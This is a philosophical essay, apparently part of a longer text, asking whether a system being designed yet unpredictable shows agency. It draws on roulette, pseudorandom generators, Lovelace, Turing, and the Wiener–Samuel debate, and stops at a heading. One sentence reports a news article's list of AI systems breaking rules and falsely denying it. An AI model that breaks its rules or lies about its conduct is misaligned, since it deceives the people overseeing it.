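# Designed but unpredictable systems, and whether unpredictability is evidence of agency

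## What do designed, unpredictable and agent mean?

A roulette wheel is a gambling device. A ring of numbered pockets turns inside a bowl, a croupier sends a small ball round the rim in the opposite direction, and players bet on the pocket where the ball will come to rest. The maker chose every detail of the wheel, including the slope of the bowl, the depth of the pockets and the order of the numbers, and checked that the finished wheel sat level. But nobody chooses the next number, and a wheel that let the maker choose it would be rigged.

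Designing a process means choosing its parts and rules, while specifying an outcome means choosing a particular result in advance. In ordinary speech "designed" covers both, because they usually go together. The maker of a music box, for example, chose the tune as well as the comb and pinned cylinder. A roulette wheel has a designed process but no specified outcome, beyond the ball landing on one of the numbers on the ring. Designers often fix the range of possible results in this way and leave open which one will occur.

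Many other artefacts have the same gap between process and outcome, including random-number generators, some ordinary computer programs, programs that search for solutions to problems, and the AI systems behind chatbots. The gap is older than computers, since roulette has it, and programs surprised their programmers in the earliest years of computing. Popular writing still tends to treat it as new. Mint's *AI surprises even its own creators*, for example, contrasts a time "when software did as it was told" with the unexpected outputs of current AI. People disagree about what follows from the gap. Some conclude that a designed thing can have nothing of its own in it, and others that a thing its makers cannot predict must be acting for itself.

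### Determined, predictable, foreseen

Someone who calls a system unpredictable might be denying any of these claims about it:

- The system is deterministic: its present state and its rules allow only one next state.
- The result is predictable in principle: an observer with the best instruments and computers that physics allows could work it out beforehand.
- The result is predictable in practice: an actual observer, with the equipment to hand, could work it out in time.
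- The designer foresaw the result: that person really did work it out.

Determinism concerns the system alone, while the other three also involve somebody who predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the two easy to confuse by describing determinism in terms of prediction. In a passage the entry quotes, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant and could therefore see the whole future.

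A simple toy shows how a deterministic system can be impossible to predict in principle. It has a red button and a green button, and a lamp of each colour. The player presses the button for the colour she expects, and the circuit lights the other lamp. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a case of this form. A predictor has to announce P, which is either 0 or 1. The device receives P and then produces A. The prediction succeeds if P = A, but the device is wired so that A = not-P, so no value of P can succeed. More computing power or a complete wiring diagram would not help. A predictor that announces 0 whenever it finds no solution may correctly infer that the device will answer 1, but if it announced 1, the device would answer 0.

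Someone who watches the toy from across the room without touching it can predict it every time. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external predictability, which is prediction by an observer outside a deterministic universe, from embedded predictability, which is the ability of some predictor inside the universe to foretell everything in it. Jenann Ismael also holds, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), that such a contrary device is physically possible. Syrakos objects, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism and shows only that nobody can predict a thing while acting to disprove the prediction. He may be right about the puzzle's significance, but even on his reading the circuit is fully determined and the player at the buttons always loses, which is enough to distinguish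 determinism from predictability.

Something can be predictable in principle but unpredictable in practice. After a dealer shuffles a pack of cards, their order is fixed, and a high-speed camera could have recorded how each card reached its place. The players have no such recording, so they can't predict the next card.

A designer can miss a result that was predictable in practice. Suppose a town makes its high street one-way and finds a week later that many drivers are cutting through a quiet lane behind the church. Anyone with a map could have spotted the short cut in ten minutes. Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped to found computer science, described a similar experience with machines. He wrote in 1950 that they often surprised him, mainly because he had not done "sufficient calculation to decide what to expect", a remark the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes in a study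 of Turing's views on free will. This kind of surprise reflects how much work the designer did, and a little more calculation might have removed it. Foreseeing a result is also weaker than specifying it. A planner who notices the short cut and goes ahead anyway has foreseen the traffic in the lane without having chosen it.

Prediction can also succeed where determinism fails. On the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing determines when a given radium atom will decay, so a lump of radium can serve as a random element, a part whose result the rest of the system does not determine. Yet physicists can predict with great confidence that about half of the radium will remain after 1,600 years.

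### Unpredictable to whom?

Suppose a man calls heads or tails on a coin that, unknown to him, has two heads. The same toss is unpredictable to him and certain to the coin's owner, because the owner knows about the coin. Two observers with the same information can also differ in how much they can compute from it.

Pseudorandom numbers make the point exactly. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic rule that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who lacks the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the definition standard in cryptography. Let G(s) be the sequence that the rule computes from a random seed s of k binary digits, and let u be a truly random sequence of the same length. Let D be any test that outputs 1 or 0 and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The generator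 is secure if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every positive number c. In plainer words, no test that finishes in a feasible time does noticeably better than chance at telling the computed sequence from a random one. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and have not proved it.

Whether the digits can be predicted depends on the observer. Someone who has the seed can run the rule and get every digit right. Someone without it, but with unlimited computing power, can try every seed until one reproduces a long stretch of the digits already seen, then use it to generate the rest. If the seed has 128 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 candidates, and a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all. Everyone else therefore has no practical way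 to predict the digits. Finzi and colleagues base their whole theory on the idea that how random or structured an object appears depends on the observer's computing resources.

Whether a system is predictable also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, an observer may be unable to predict the exact state far ahead but still able to learn how often each kind of state occurs. Scott Aaronson's essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) counts a system as predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outside observer calculate reliable probabilities for its future behaviour without destroying the system. A lump of radium is predictable by this standard, although nobody can say exactly when the next atom will decay. A forum post, *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, makes a similar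 distinction. It argues that knowing something behaves randomly is already a prediction about it, and that uncertainty is deeper when the observer cannot even assign probabilities to the outcomes.

"Unpredictable" is therefore incomplete by itself, like "to the left". To complete it, we have to specify who is trying to predict the system, what information, computing power and time they have, and whether what they can't predict is a single result or the odds. People who report that an AI system's makers could not predict it usually specify only who was trying to predict it.

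### Agency, free will and thought

Philosophers disagree about what all three words mean, so it helps to start with definitions minimal enough for most sides to accept.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals, adjusting the means to the circumstances. A spider that repairs its torn web from a new anchor point gives some evidence of agency. Free will is the capacity to choose between alternatives and to control the resulting action. Theories differ on what free will requires, especially on whether anyone could have it in a deterministic world. Thought, in a similarly minimal sense, is getting from information to a conclusion or a plan by steps that depend on what the information is about.

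Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) gives three conditions for free will. An entity must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its own intentional states must make the difference to what it does. Some philosophers reject the second condition, as List acknowledges, but separating the conditions is useful even to them because it shows that evidence of agency bears only on the first. An addict who crosses a city at night, talks his way past a doorman and borrows money to get a dose is pursuing a goal and adapting his means to it. That is good evidence of agency, but it does not show that he was free to stay at home. List counts people who act out of compulsion as lacking free will.

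Thought is just as easy to separate from the other two. A woman who lies awake doing long division in her head is thinking. If she gets the right answer, that is evidence that she worked it out, but hardly evidence about whether she could have chosen to go to sleep instead. The spider's repair may involve very little thought.

List treats consciousness, or subjective experience, as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, though he notes that some philosophers think agency itself depends on it. He also distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which requires a capacity for moral judgement as well as free will. Someone who argues that a machine "has a mind" may mean any of these, and their evidence may support only one of them.

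### Search programs, networks and language models

A search program generates candidate solutions and tests them. Turing gave the small example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can start at 51, try each number in turn, and stop at 81, on the thirty-first try, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The programmer wrote the test and the order of the trials, and did not need to know the answer. Many search programs use a score instead of a pass-or-fail test. This score is the objective, and the program looks for candidates that raise or lower it. List describes a simple chess program that considers every legal move and plays the one that scores best on its objective.

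A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers that stand for, say, a picture, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs numbers that stand for an answer. The adjustable numbers control how strongly each part of one layer affects the next, and a large network has billions of them.

A program sets those numbers automatically, in a process called training. It runs the network on examples, scores the results on an objective, calculates which small change to each number would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle a vast number of times. The examples need not come from people. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned from the rules of each game and a training method, with no record of human play. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the method are both simple to describe, while the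 trained networks are large and play better than any human.

A language model is a neural network that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from the fragments before it. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, a program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The pick often involves a pseudorandom draw, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

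### Two inferences

A common argument is that because people designed a system, nothing in its output is its own. Ada Lovelace gave a well-known early version in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, could not originate anything. The argument also assumes that whoever designs a process is the author of every result it produces.

The opposite argument is that if a system's makers could not predict it, it acts for itself. This assumes that whatever the makers did not foresee must come from some will or mind in the system. Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?* comes close to this reasoning when it describes AI companies as shocked by their own systems and then asks, "Does it have a mind of its own now?" The article also lists broken rules and false denials, which are a different kind of evidence from the makers' shock and may deserve more weight.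 Not everyone who calls AI an agent relies on surprise. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari rests his case on the claim that AI can learn, change and make decisions by itself, which could be true even of a system whose makers foresaw everything it did.

A roulette wheel is designed, and its maker cannot predict the next number. If being designed meant that nothing in a system's output was its own, and being unpredictable meant that the system was acting for itself, both conclusions would apply to the wheel. They contradict each other, so at least one of the inferences must fail or apply to fewer things than its wording suggests.

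## Can a machine produce only what its makers put in?

Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he never completed, was to be purely mechanical, working with wheels and cards. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quotes Ada Lovelace as writing that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. Taken literally, this leaves open whether it could also do things that nobody knew how to order. Turing restated her remark as the stronger claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do, which is what people now usually mean by Lovelace's objection. The stronger reading is natural, since an engine that originates nothing must get everything it produces from somewhere else. The Lovelace Test, a test of machine thought proposed in 2001, is named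 after her.

### Turing's replies

Turing began with the evidence that Lovelace had. The physicist Douglas Hartree had pointed out in 1949 that her remark did not rule out building equipment that would "think for itself", although the machines of her time did not seem able to. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another. So if any such machine can originate something, an enlarged Analytical Engine could at least have imitated it. This doesn't show that any machine does originate anything, and Turing did not claim that it did. But it does mean that Lovelace could have described the engine's plans correctly without being able to know what some future program would make it do.

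Turing then considered two ways of making "originate" more definite. The first is to say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them, or come from following well-known general principles. The second is to say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he calculated too little and too carelessly. He would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

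Turing thought his critic would probably reply that the surprise came from a "creative mental act" on Turing's part and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that this changes the subject and returns to an argument he had already discussed. In that argument, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing added that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative mental act when the surprise comes from a man or a book. If the observer's mental act were enough reason to deny the machine credit, it would also be enough reason to deny credit to a friend who tells an unexpected joke.

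That is a good answer to the retort, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves any credit. We contribute as much to our surprise at a clap of thunder as to our surprise at the joke, so we can't use the observer's contribution to tell whether a mind produced the surprising thing. Turing's example of the book could even help his critic, because a reader surprised by a plot twist credits the novelist, and someone who agrees with Lovelace will want to credit the programmer for a program's output.

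Turing also explained why people find it so hard to believe that machines can surprise us. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences too. He called this assumption useful in many circumstances but false, and thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. Sudoku is a counterexample. The printed digits allow only one solution, and the solver can see all of those digits from the start, but filling in the rest may still take half an hour. Turing wrote that people who forget that the assumption is false go on to assume that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

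Turing's remaining reply concerned machines that learn. On Lovelace's picture, he suggested, a machine responds to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding for a while and then falling silent. In an atomic pile above a certain size, by contrast, a single neutron from outside can start a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. His more practical proposal was to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and teach it, partly by rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer aims instead to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

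Turing argued that a machine can learn while its basic rules stay fixed, because lesser, temporary rules can change under them. This answers the objection that a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, and so cannot change. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison helps because the people who wrote the Constitution laid down how Congress makes laws, but did not write the laws that Congress went on to pass.

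### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute resumed in 1960, when the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener had earlier written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from this belief, that they would always be able to step in and change what a machine was doing.

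Wiener's main evidence came from programs that play checkers. The programmer supplies a list of factors, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move. The program gives each factor a weight, plays, and revises the weights based on which games it won and lost. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours, such programs could play markedly better than the people who programmed them. He conceded that the list of factors might be rigid, but argued that the programs still showed originality in their unforeseen tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

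Much of the article is about speed. Wiener accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished by then, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. A bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learned its strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener advised people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

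None of these examples requires the machine to have a will. Somebody gave the factory its purpose, and the owner's mistake was to give it the wrong one. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men* whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that there was such a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people. But he went further in the *Science* article, where he compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A reader could fairly take this to mean that machines would develop aims of their own.

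Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, published a refutation that September. His own *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* had reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, so he accepted Wiener's evidence but disputed the conclusions Wiener drew from it. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. He concluded that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

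Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But he praised a paper from the 1950s in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, and that machines merely gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this conclusion still held. Wiener's 1960 example of the bottle factory illustrates it rather well, so the two men probably agreed more than Samuel realised. Wiener's claim that we may lose control of a machine and Samuel's claim that it has no will can both be true.

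### Axioms and theorems

Samuel's argument depends on the phrase "put in", which could mean that a result follows from the programmer's instructions, that the programmer knew it would follow, or that the programmer intended it. If a deterministic program is running properly, all of its output follows from its instructions and the data it receives. But this does not show that the programmer intended the output, which Samuel must show in order to attribute the machine's apparent intentions to the programmer.

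Mathematics has the same gap. Axioms are the statements a mathematician assumes at the outset, and theorems are the statements that follow from them by logic. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Someone who knows this and understands multiplication needs very little else to work out whether the primes ever run out. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime must be missing from the list. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and both of those primes are missing. No finite list is complete, so the primes never run out. Each step is easy, yet plenty of people know what a prime is for years without realising this.

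An author can also miss what follows from axioms that he chose himself. In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege published a set of axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. They implied that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself. Let R be the set of everything that meets this condition. If R is a member of itself, then it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, then it meets the condition, so it is a member. In symbols,

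R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R,

which is a contradiction. It followed from Frege's axioms and he had chosen every one of them. He certainly had not known about it, and it ruined the project that he wrote the axioms for, so it would be absurd to count it among his intentions.

Someone can know a set of premises without knowing everything that follows from them. People can also intend something without intending all its consequences, even those they foresee. For example, a planner may expect a one-way street to send traffic down a nearby lane without intending that result. Samuel's argument needs some version of the assumption, which Turing had already rejected, that whoever has the premises also has the conclusions.

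Samuel did allow for results that the programmer never thought of, which is why he included subsidiary intentions. If a checkers program gives up one piece to capture two, the programmer may never have considered that exchange. But he wanted the program to win, and the exchange is a means of winning, so the apparent intention seems to derive from his. The bottle factory is harder to explain this way, because its overproduction follows from the instruction to maximise output but defeats the owner's reason for giving it, which was to make money. So "derived from the programmer's intentions" could mean derived from what he wrote or from what he wanted. Samuel is right that the results derive from what the programmer wrote, but they are the programmer's own only if they derive from what he wanted.

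Samuel cannot put such cases down to malfunction either. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly produces a falsehood. For instance, a program that generalises from past cases will sometimes reach a false conclusion that nobody wrote into it.

A learning program also takes input from people other than its makers. Wiener pointed out that a game-playing program learns from a record that includes its opponents' moves, and even games between players it has never played against. If we count all of this as input, we can still say that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. But this no longer shows that the output belongs to the machine's makers, because much of the input came from other people.

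Some writers of the period thought that a programmer must at least be able to state how a task is done. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, cites the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who observed that people who recognise a pattern often can't say how they do it. Burck held that a researcher must still specify the method to make a machine simulate the skill. Samuel's own program poses a problem for this view because, by his account, he gave it an incomplete list of factors that might matter in checkers, without knowing how much weight each should have.

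### What remains of Samuel's point

This shows only that one argument for Samuel's conclusion about machines fails, and the conclusion may still be true. The contradiction in Frege's axioms surprised Frege, but nobody supposes that the axioms had a will. Even if a programmer could never have derived a program's output, that would show that the derivation was too hard for the programmer, not that the program wanted anything.

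Baffling output is also very easy to produce. Turing remarked that most programs we could put into a computer would make it do things that made no sense to us or looked completely random. He thought intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the strict discipline of ordinary computation. If he was right, a typist who filled a computer's memory with arbitrary instructions would probably be baffled by the result, but would have no reason to think she had created a will. So Samuel could concede to Wiener that the checkers program used unforeseen tactics and still deny that it had a will.

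But he also made the stronger claim that a machine's apparent intentions are not its own because they derive from the programmer's. That inference doesn't work for people. Suppose a company sends an employee to Rotterdam to buy a warehouse, and she decides to see the cheaper building first and to keep quiet about her deadline. Both intentions are hers, even though they derive from her employer's through her instructions.

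Samuel could reply that she had a will before she took the job and could have refused to go, whereas the machine had nothing of the kind before someone programmed it. That may well be the important difference between them. But he would then be assuming that the machine has no will, which is what he set out to prove. To settle the matter, he would need to say what having a will involves and show that the machine lacks it. Whether its programmer could foresee its moves would have little bearing on that.

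### What Samuel's view implies about people

Samuel argued that his opponents must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. He evidently expected them to reject both, and he must have rejected the second because he thought that people have wills and that their actions are not mechanical. His contrast between people and machines therefore depends on a claim about people, which could not be confirmed by inspecting a computer.

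Many philosophers also reject this claim. According to compatibilism, free will can exist even if everything is determined. A compatibilist can therefore accept that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's and still deny that the human will is an illusion, an option that Samuel's choice leaves out. Compatibilists needn't conclude that checkers programs have wills, since they may think a will requires abilities that no checkers program has, such as being able to reconsider one's goals. But they can't deny that a machine has a will merely because it is mechanical.

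Someone who shares Samuel's view has to say what people have that machines lack. Adding chance to a mechanism doesn't seem to be enough, since a computer can have a random element too. Turing mentioned that some people described such computers as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. Samuel would presumably have rejected it too, because a computer that uses a die roll is still following its instructions. He therefore needs something in human beings that is neither mechanism nor chance.

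The claim that derived intentions belong to someone else also causes problems when we apply it to people. Turing compared designing his child program to evolution, matching the program's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Nobody chooses their genes or their first teachers. If intentions are not our own when they come from outside, by rules we did not choose, it's hard to see which of our intentions would be.

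Natural selection has no intentions, so our intentions can't really belong to it. A program, however, has a programmer with intentions of his own, and this difference favours Samuel. But parents have intentions too. A mother who wants her daughter to be a surgeon may buy her a toy stethoscope at four, talk about the operating theatre at dinner and pay for a chemistry tutor. If it works, the daughter's ambition derives from her mother's, perhaps just as her mother planned, but it is still the daughter's own.

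## How can a roulette wheel be designed yet unpredictable?

Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. This is true of roulette if we count everything that goes in. The maker supplies the bowl, the pockets and the ball, but the croupier supplies the push, and the winning number depends on both. The maker finishes the wheel before anyone makes the pushes that will produce its results.

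### From the push to the pocket

Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, give a simple model of what happens next. At first the ball is moving fast enough to stay against the rim, while friction slows it at a roughly constant rate. On a level wheel it always leaves the rim at the same speed, when

ω² = (g/r) tan α.

Here ω is the ball's angular speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the track and α is the slope of the bowl. A harder push therefore makes the ball stay up longer and travel further round the track, but it still comes down in the same way. After leaving the rim, the ball spirals inwards, usually hits one of several metal deflectors, drops onto the turning wheel and bounces over the dividers between the pockets until it settles.

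Suppose the ball starts at 2 revolutions per second, loses 0.1 revolutions per second every second, and leaves the rim when it slows to 0.5. It stays on the rim for 15 seconds and goes round 18.75 times. If the croupier starts it just 1% faster, it stays up for 15.2 seconds and goes round about 19.15 times. In the extra 0.2 seconds the wheel, turning the other way at 0.3 revolutions per second, moves another 0.06 of a turn. Together these changes shift where the ball lands by nearly half the wheel, or about 17 pockets. A change of one part in 1,700 in the starting speed is enough to shift it by one pocket, and no croupier can repeat a throw that precisely.

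The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908) had made the same point in *Chance* with an even simpler wheel, a needle spun on a dial with a hundred alternating red and black sections. In ten turns the needle passes a thousand sections, so a change of about a thousandth in the push is enough to change the colour. A person can't feel a difference that small, but it decides whether he wins or loses his stake. Small and Tse credit this discussion with introducing the idea of sensitivity to initial conditions, which became central to chaos theory.

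### How the maker fixes the odds

Poincaré also explained why red and black come up equally often on such a dial. Ordered by strength, the possible pushes fall into narrow bands that alternate between red and black. We don't know how likely each band is, since that depends on the person's arm. But if the likelihood changes smoothly with strength, neighbouring bands are almost equally likely, so the total probabilities of red and black are about equal. Someone with a strong arm and someone with a weak arm will use different parts of the range, but both will get red about half the time.

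The philosopher Michael Strevens develops this reasoning into a general account in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. He considers a wheel on which, within any small range of starting speeds, the same proportion of speeds leads to red, and he calls this proportion the strike ratio. It depends on the wheel's construction, so if the maker repaints it with a third of its sections red, the strike ratio for red becomes one third. If the wheel wobbles, there may be no constant proportion.

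The odds also depend on how people spin the wheel. If a croupier could control his pushes well enough that most fell inside the red bands, red would win more than half the time even on a perfectly made wheel. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the smooth spread of speeds that rules this out. Strevens relies on how often people actually spin at each speed, while Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, relies on the degrees of belief it would be reasonable to have about the speed. They disagree about what probability means when physical laws determine every result. On either view, the maker can set the odds without knowing the speed of any particular push.

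A European wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green zero. A gambler who bets one unit on red gains one unit with probability 18/37 and loses one with probability 19/37, so on average the house keeps

19/37 − 18/37 = 1/37,

or about 2.7% of each stake. Small and Tse say that wheels in the eighteenth century had only 36 pockets, which made the game fair. The extra pocket is the whole source of the house's advantage. American wheels have 38 pockets, and the same calculation gives the house 2/38, or about 5.3%.

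Over 10,000 one-unit, even-money bets on separate spins of a European wheel, the house expects to win 10,000/37, or about 270 units. It wins or loses one unit on each bet, with a variance of 1 − (1/37)², which is almost exactly 1. The variances of independent bets add up, so the total has a variance of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 100 units. The house will usually finish between 70 and 470 units ahead, and will finish behind only about three times in a thousand. Over a million bets, it expects to win about 27,000 units with a standard deviation of only 1,000, so a casino manager can budget for next year's income from a wheel without being able to predict any single spin.

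Poincaré used life insurance to show that such predictions don't depend on ignorance. An insurer doesn't know when each customer will die but still pays its shareholders a dividend. If a doctor told the manager everything about the customers' health after they had signed their policies, the dividend would stay the same.

But makers can get the odds wrong. Small and Tse retell the story of an English mechanic named Jagger, who went to Monte Carlo in 1873 with six assistants and recorded the results at six tables for five weeks. Each wheel favoured certain numbers because of slight flaws in its construction. He bet on those numbers and, according to a popular account, eventually left with £65,000. Jagger still could not predict any single spin, but he knew the odds better than the casino did.

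### Predicting the ball

Casinos have traditionally accepted bets for some time after the croupier launches the ball, so an observer has a chance to measure the push instead of guessing it. In *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*, Thorp (1998) recalls having this idea in 1955 as a physics student in California, when the ball seemed to him like a planet on a predictable path. In 1960 he began working on it with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They bought a full-sized wheel from Reno and practised timing the ball with a switch until their typical error fell from about 0.03 to 0.01 seconds.

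Their computer had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette packet. The wearer operated it with his big toes, using switches hidden in his shoes. After he timed the wheel, the computer began playing a scale of eight tones, one for each eighth of the wheel as it passed a reference mark. He then pressed a switch twice to time one revolution of the ball. The tones stopped at the second press, and the last one indicated which eighth to bet on.

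In the laboratory, Thorp and Shannon achieved an expected gain of about 44% on the best single number and 43% on the best eighth of the wheel. A winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so a bet that wins with probability p has an expected return of 36p − 1, which equals 0.44 when p = 0.04. Their computer had therefore raised the chance of picking the right number from 2.7% to about 4%, and where the ball would land was still very uncertain. The computer's errors had a standard deviation of about ten pockets, and it could still have made money with a standard deviation of up to about sixteen.

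The two men and their wives tested the computer in Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, betting with ten-cent chips. Thorp reports that it worked very well except that the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, so they never bet seriously. The 44% is therefore an expectation calculated from laboratory work, not a result from long play in a casino.

Small and Tse tried two methods on a casino-grade wheel. In the first, a person pressed a button each time the ball and the wheel passed a fixed point, and a computer estimated their speeds. This method picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. A winning bet on 18 numbers doubles the stake, so the return was 2 × 13/22 − 1, or about 18%. This is weak evidence that the method works, even by their reported p-value of below 0.15. Someone betting blindly on 18 of the 37 numbers would win at least 13 of 22 bets about 22% of the time.

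In Small and Tse's second method, a camera above the wheel took about 90 pictures a second, and a program used them to predict where the ball would meet the deflectors. Over 700 spins, the ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than expected by chance, and in a pocket about a quarter of a wheel before it less often than expected by chance. For 30 of the 37 pockets, though, the results were within the range expected from chance. Small and Tse do not give a return for this method. Their model treats everything after the ball reaches the deflectors as random, so much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the bouncing.

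Thorp observed in 1969 that when casinos remove the flaws that someone like Jagger could exploit, they also make the ball's motion smoother and easier to predict from its speed. But casinos can stop this kind of prediction completely by refusing bets once the ball is moving. Even with the same wheel and the same computer in his shoe, the gambler would then get his measurement too late to use it.

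### A generator on paper

A gambler has to measure the push, and he can only do so approximately. A computer stores its numbers as exact digits, so someone who knows a pseudorandom generator's rule and starting number has nothing to measure. A very small generator shows how this works. Multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder:

x → (5x + 3) mod 16.

From a seed of 7, the first step gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next gives 33, which leaves 1. Continuing in this way produces

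7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then 7 again, after which the whole list repeats. At a glance the numbers look fairly jumbled, but anyone who has the rule and sees one of them can work out all the rest.

An observer who doesn't know the rule can still find patterns that help predict the next number. Odd and even numbers alternate, because multiplying by 5 keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even, adding 3 switches them, and subtracting multiples of 16 has no effect on this. The remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0, which cuts the possibilities for the next number from sixteen to four. An observer who knows that the rule is to multiply, add and take the remainder after division by 16 can work out the rest from the first three numbers. The numbers change by −1 from 7 to 6 and by −5 from 6 to 1, so the multiplier must be 5. Since 5 × 7 =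 35 leaves a remainder of 3, and the next number is 6, the amount added must be 3.

Cryptographers need generators that leave no such clues, a requirement they often state as the next-bit test. A predictor reads any number of binary digits from the start of the sequence and then guesses the next one. Random guessing is right half the time, and the generator passes if no predictor that runs in a feasible time can do noticeably better. The small generator fails, since a predictor that guesses "odd" after every even number is never wrong.

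In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that this requirement, though it looks weaker, is equivalent to being indistinguishable from random digits by any feasible test. Suppose some test can tell a thousand generated digits from a thousand random ones. If the random digits are replaced with generated ones, one at a time from the left, the probability of passing the test must change along the way, and at least one of the thousand replacements must account for at least a thousandth of the total change. At that position the test gives different results, on average, for the generator's true next digit and for a random digit. A predictor can use this difference to guess the next digit slightly better than chance.

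Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, because it is quick and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes. One well-known generator repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large secret primes, and outputs the remainder's last binary digit. Anyone who could predict those digits efficiently could also find the primes.

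But mathematicians have not proved that the primes can't be found quickly. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is easy to solve, a question that has been open since the 1970s. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly, so this generator's digits are unpredictable only to observers who don't have one.

### Turing's challenge

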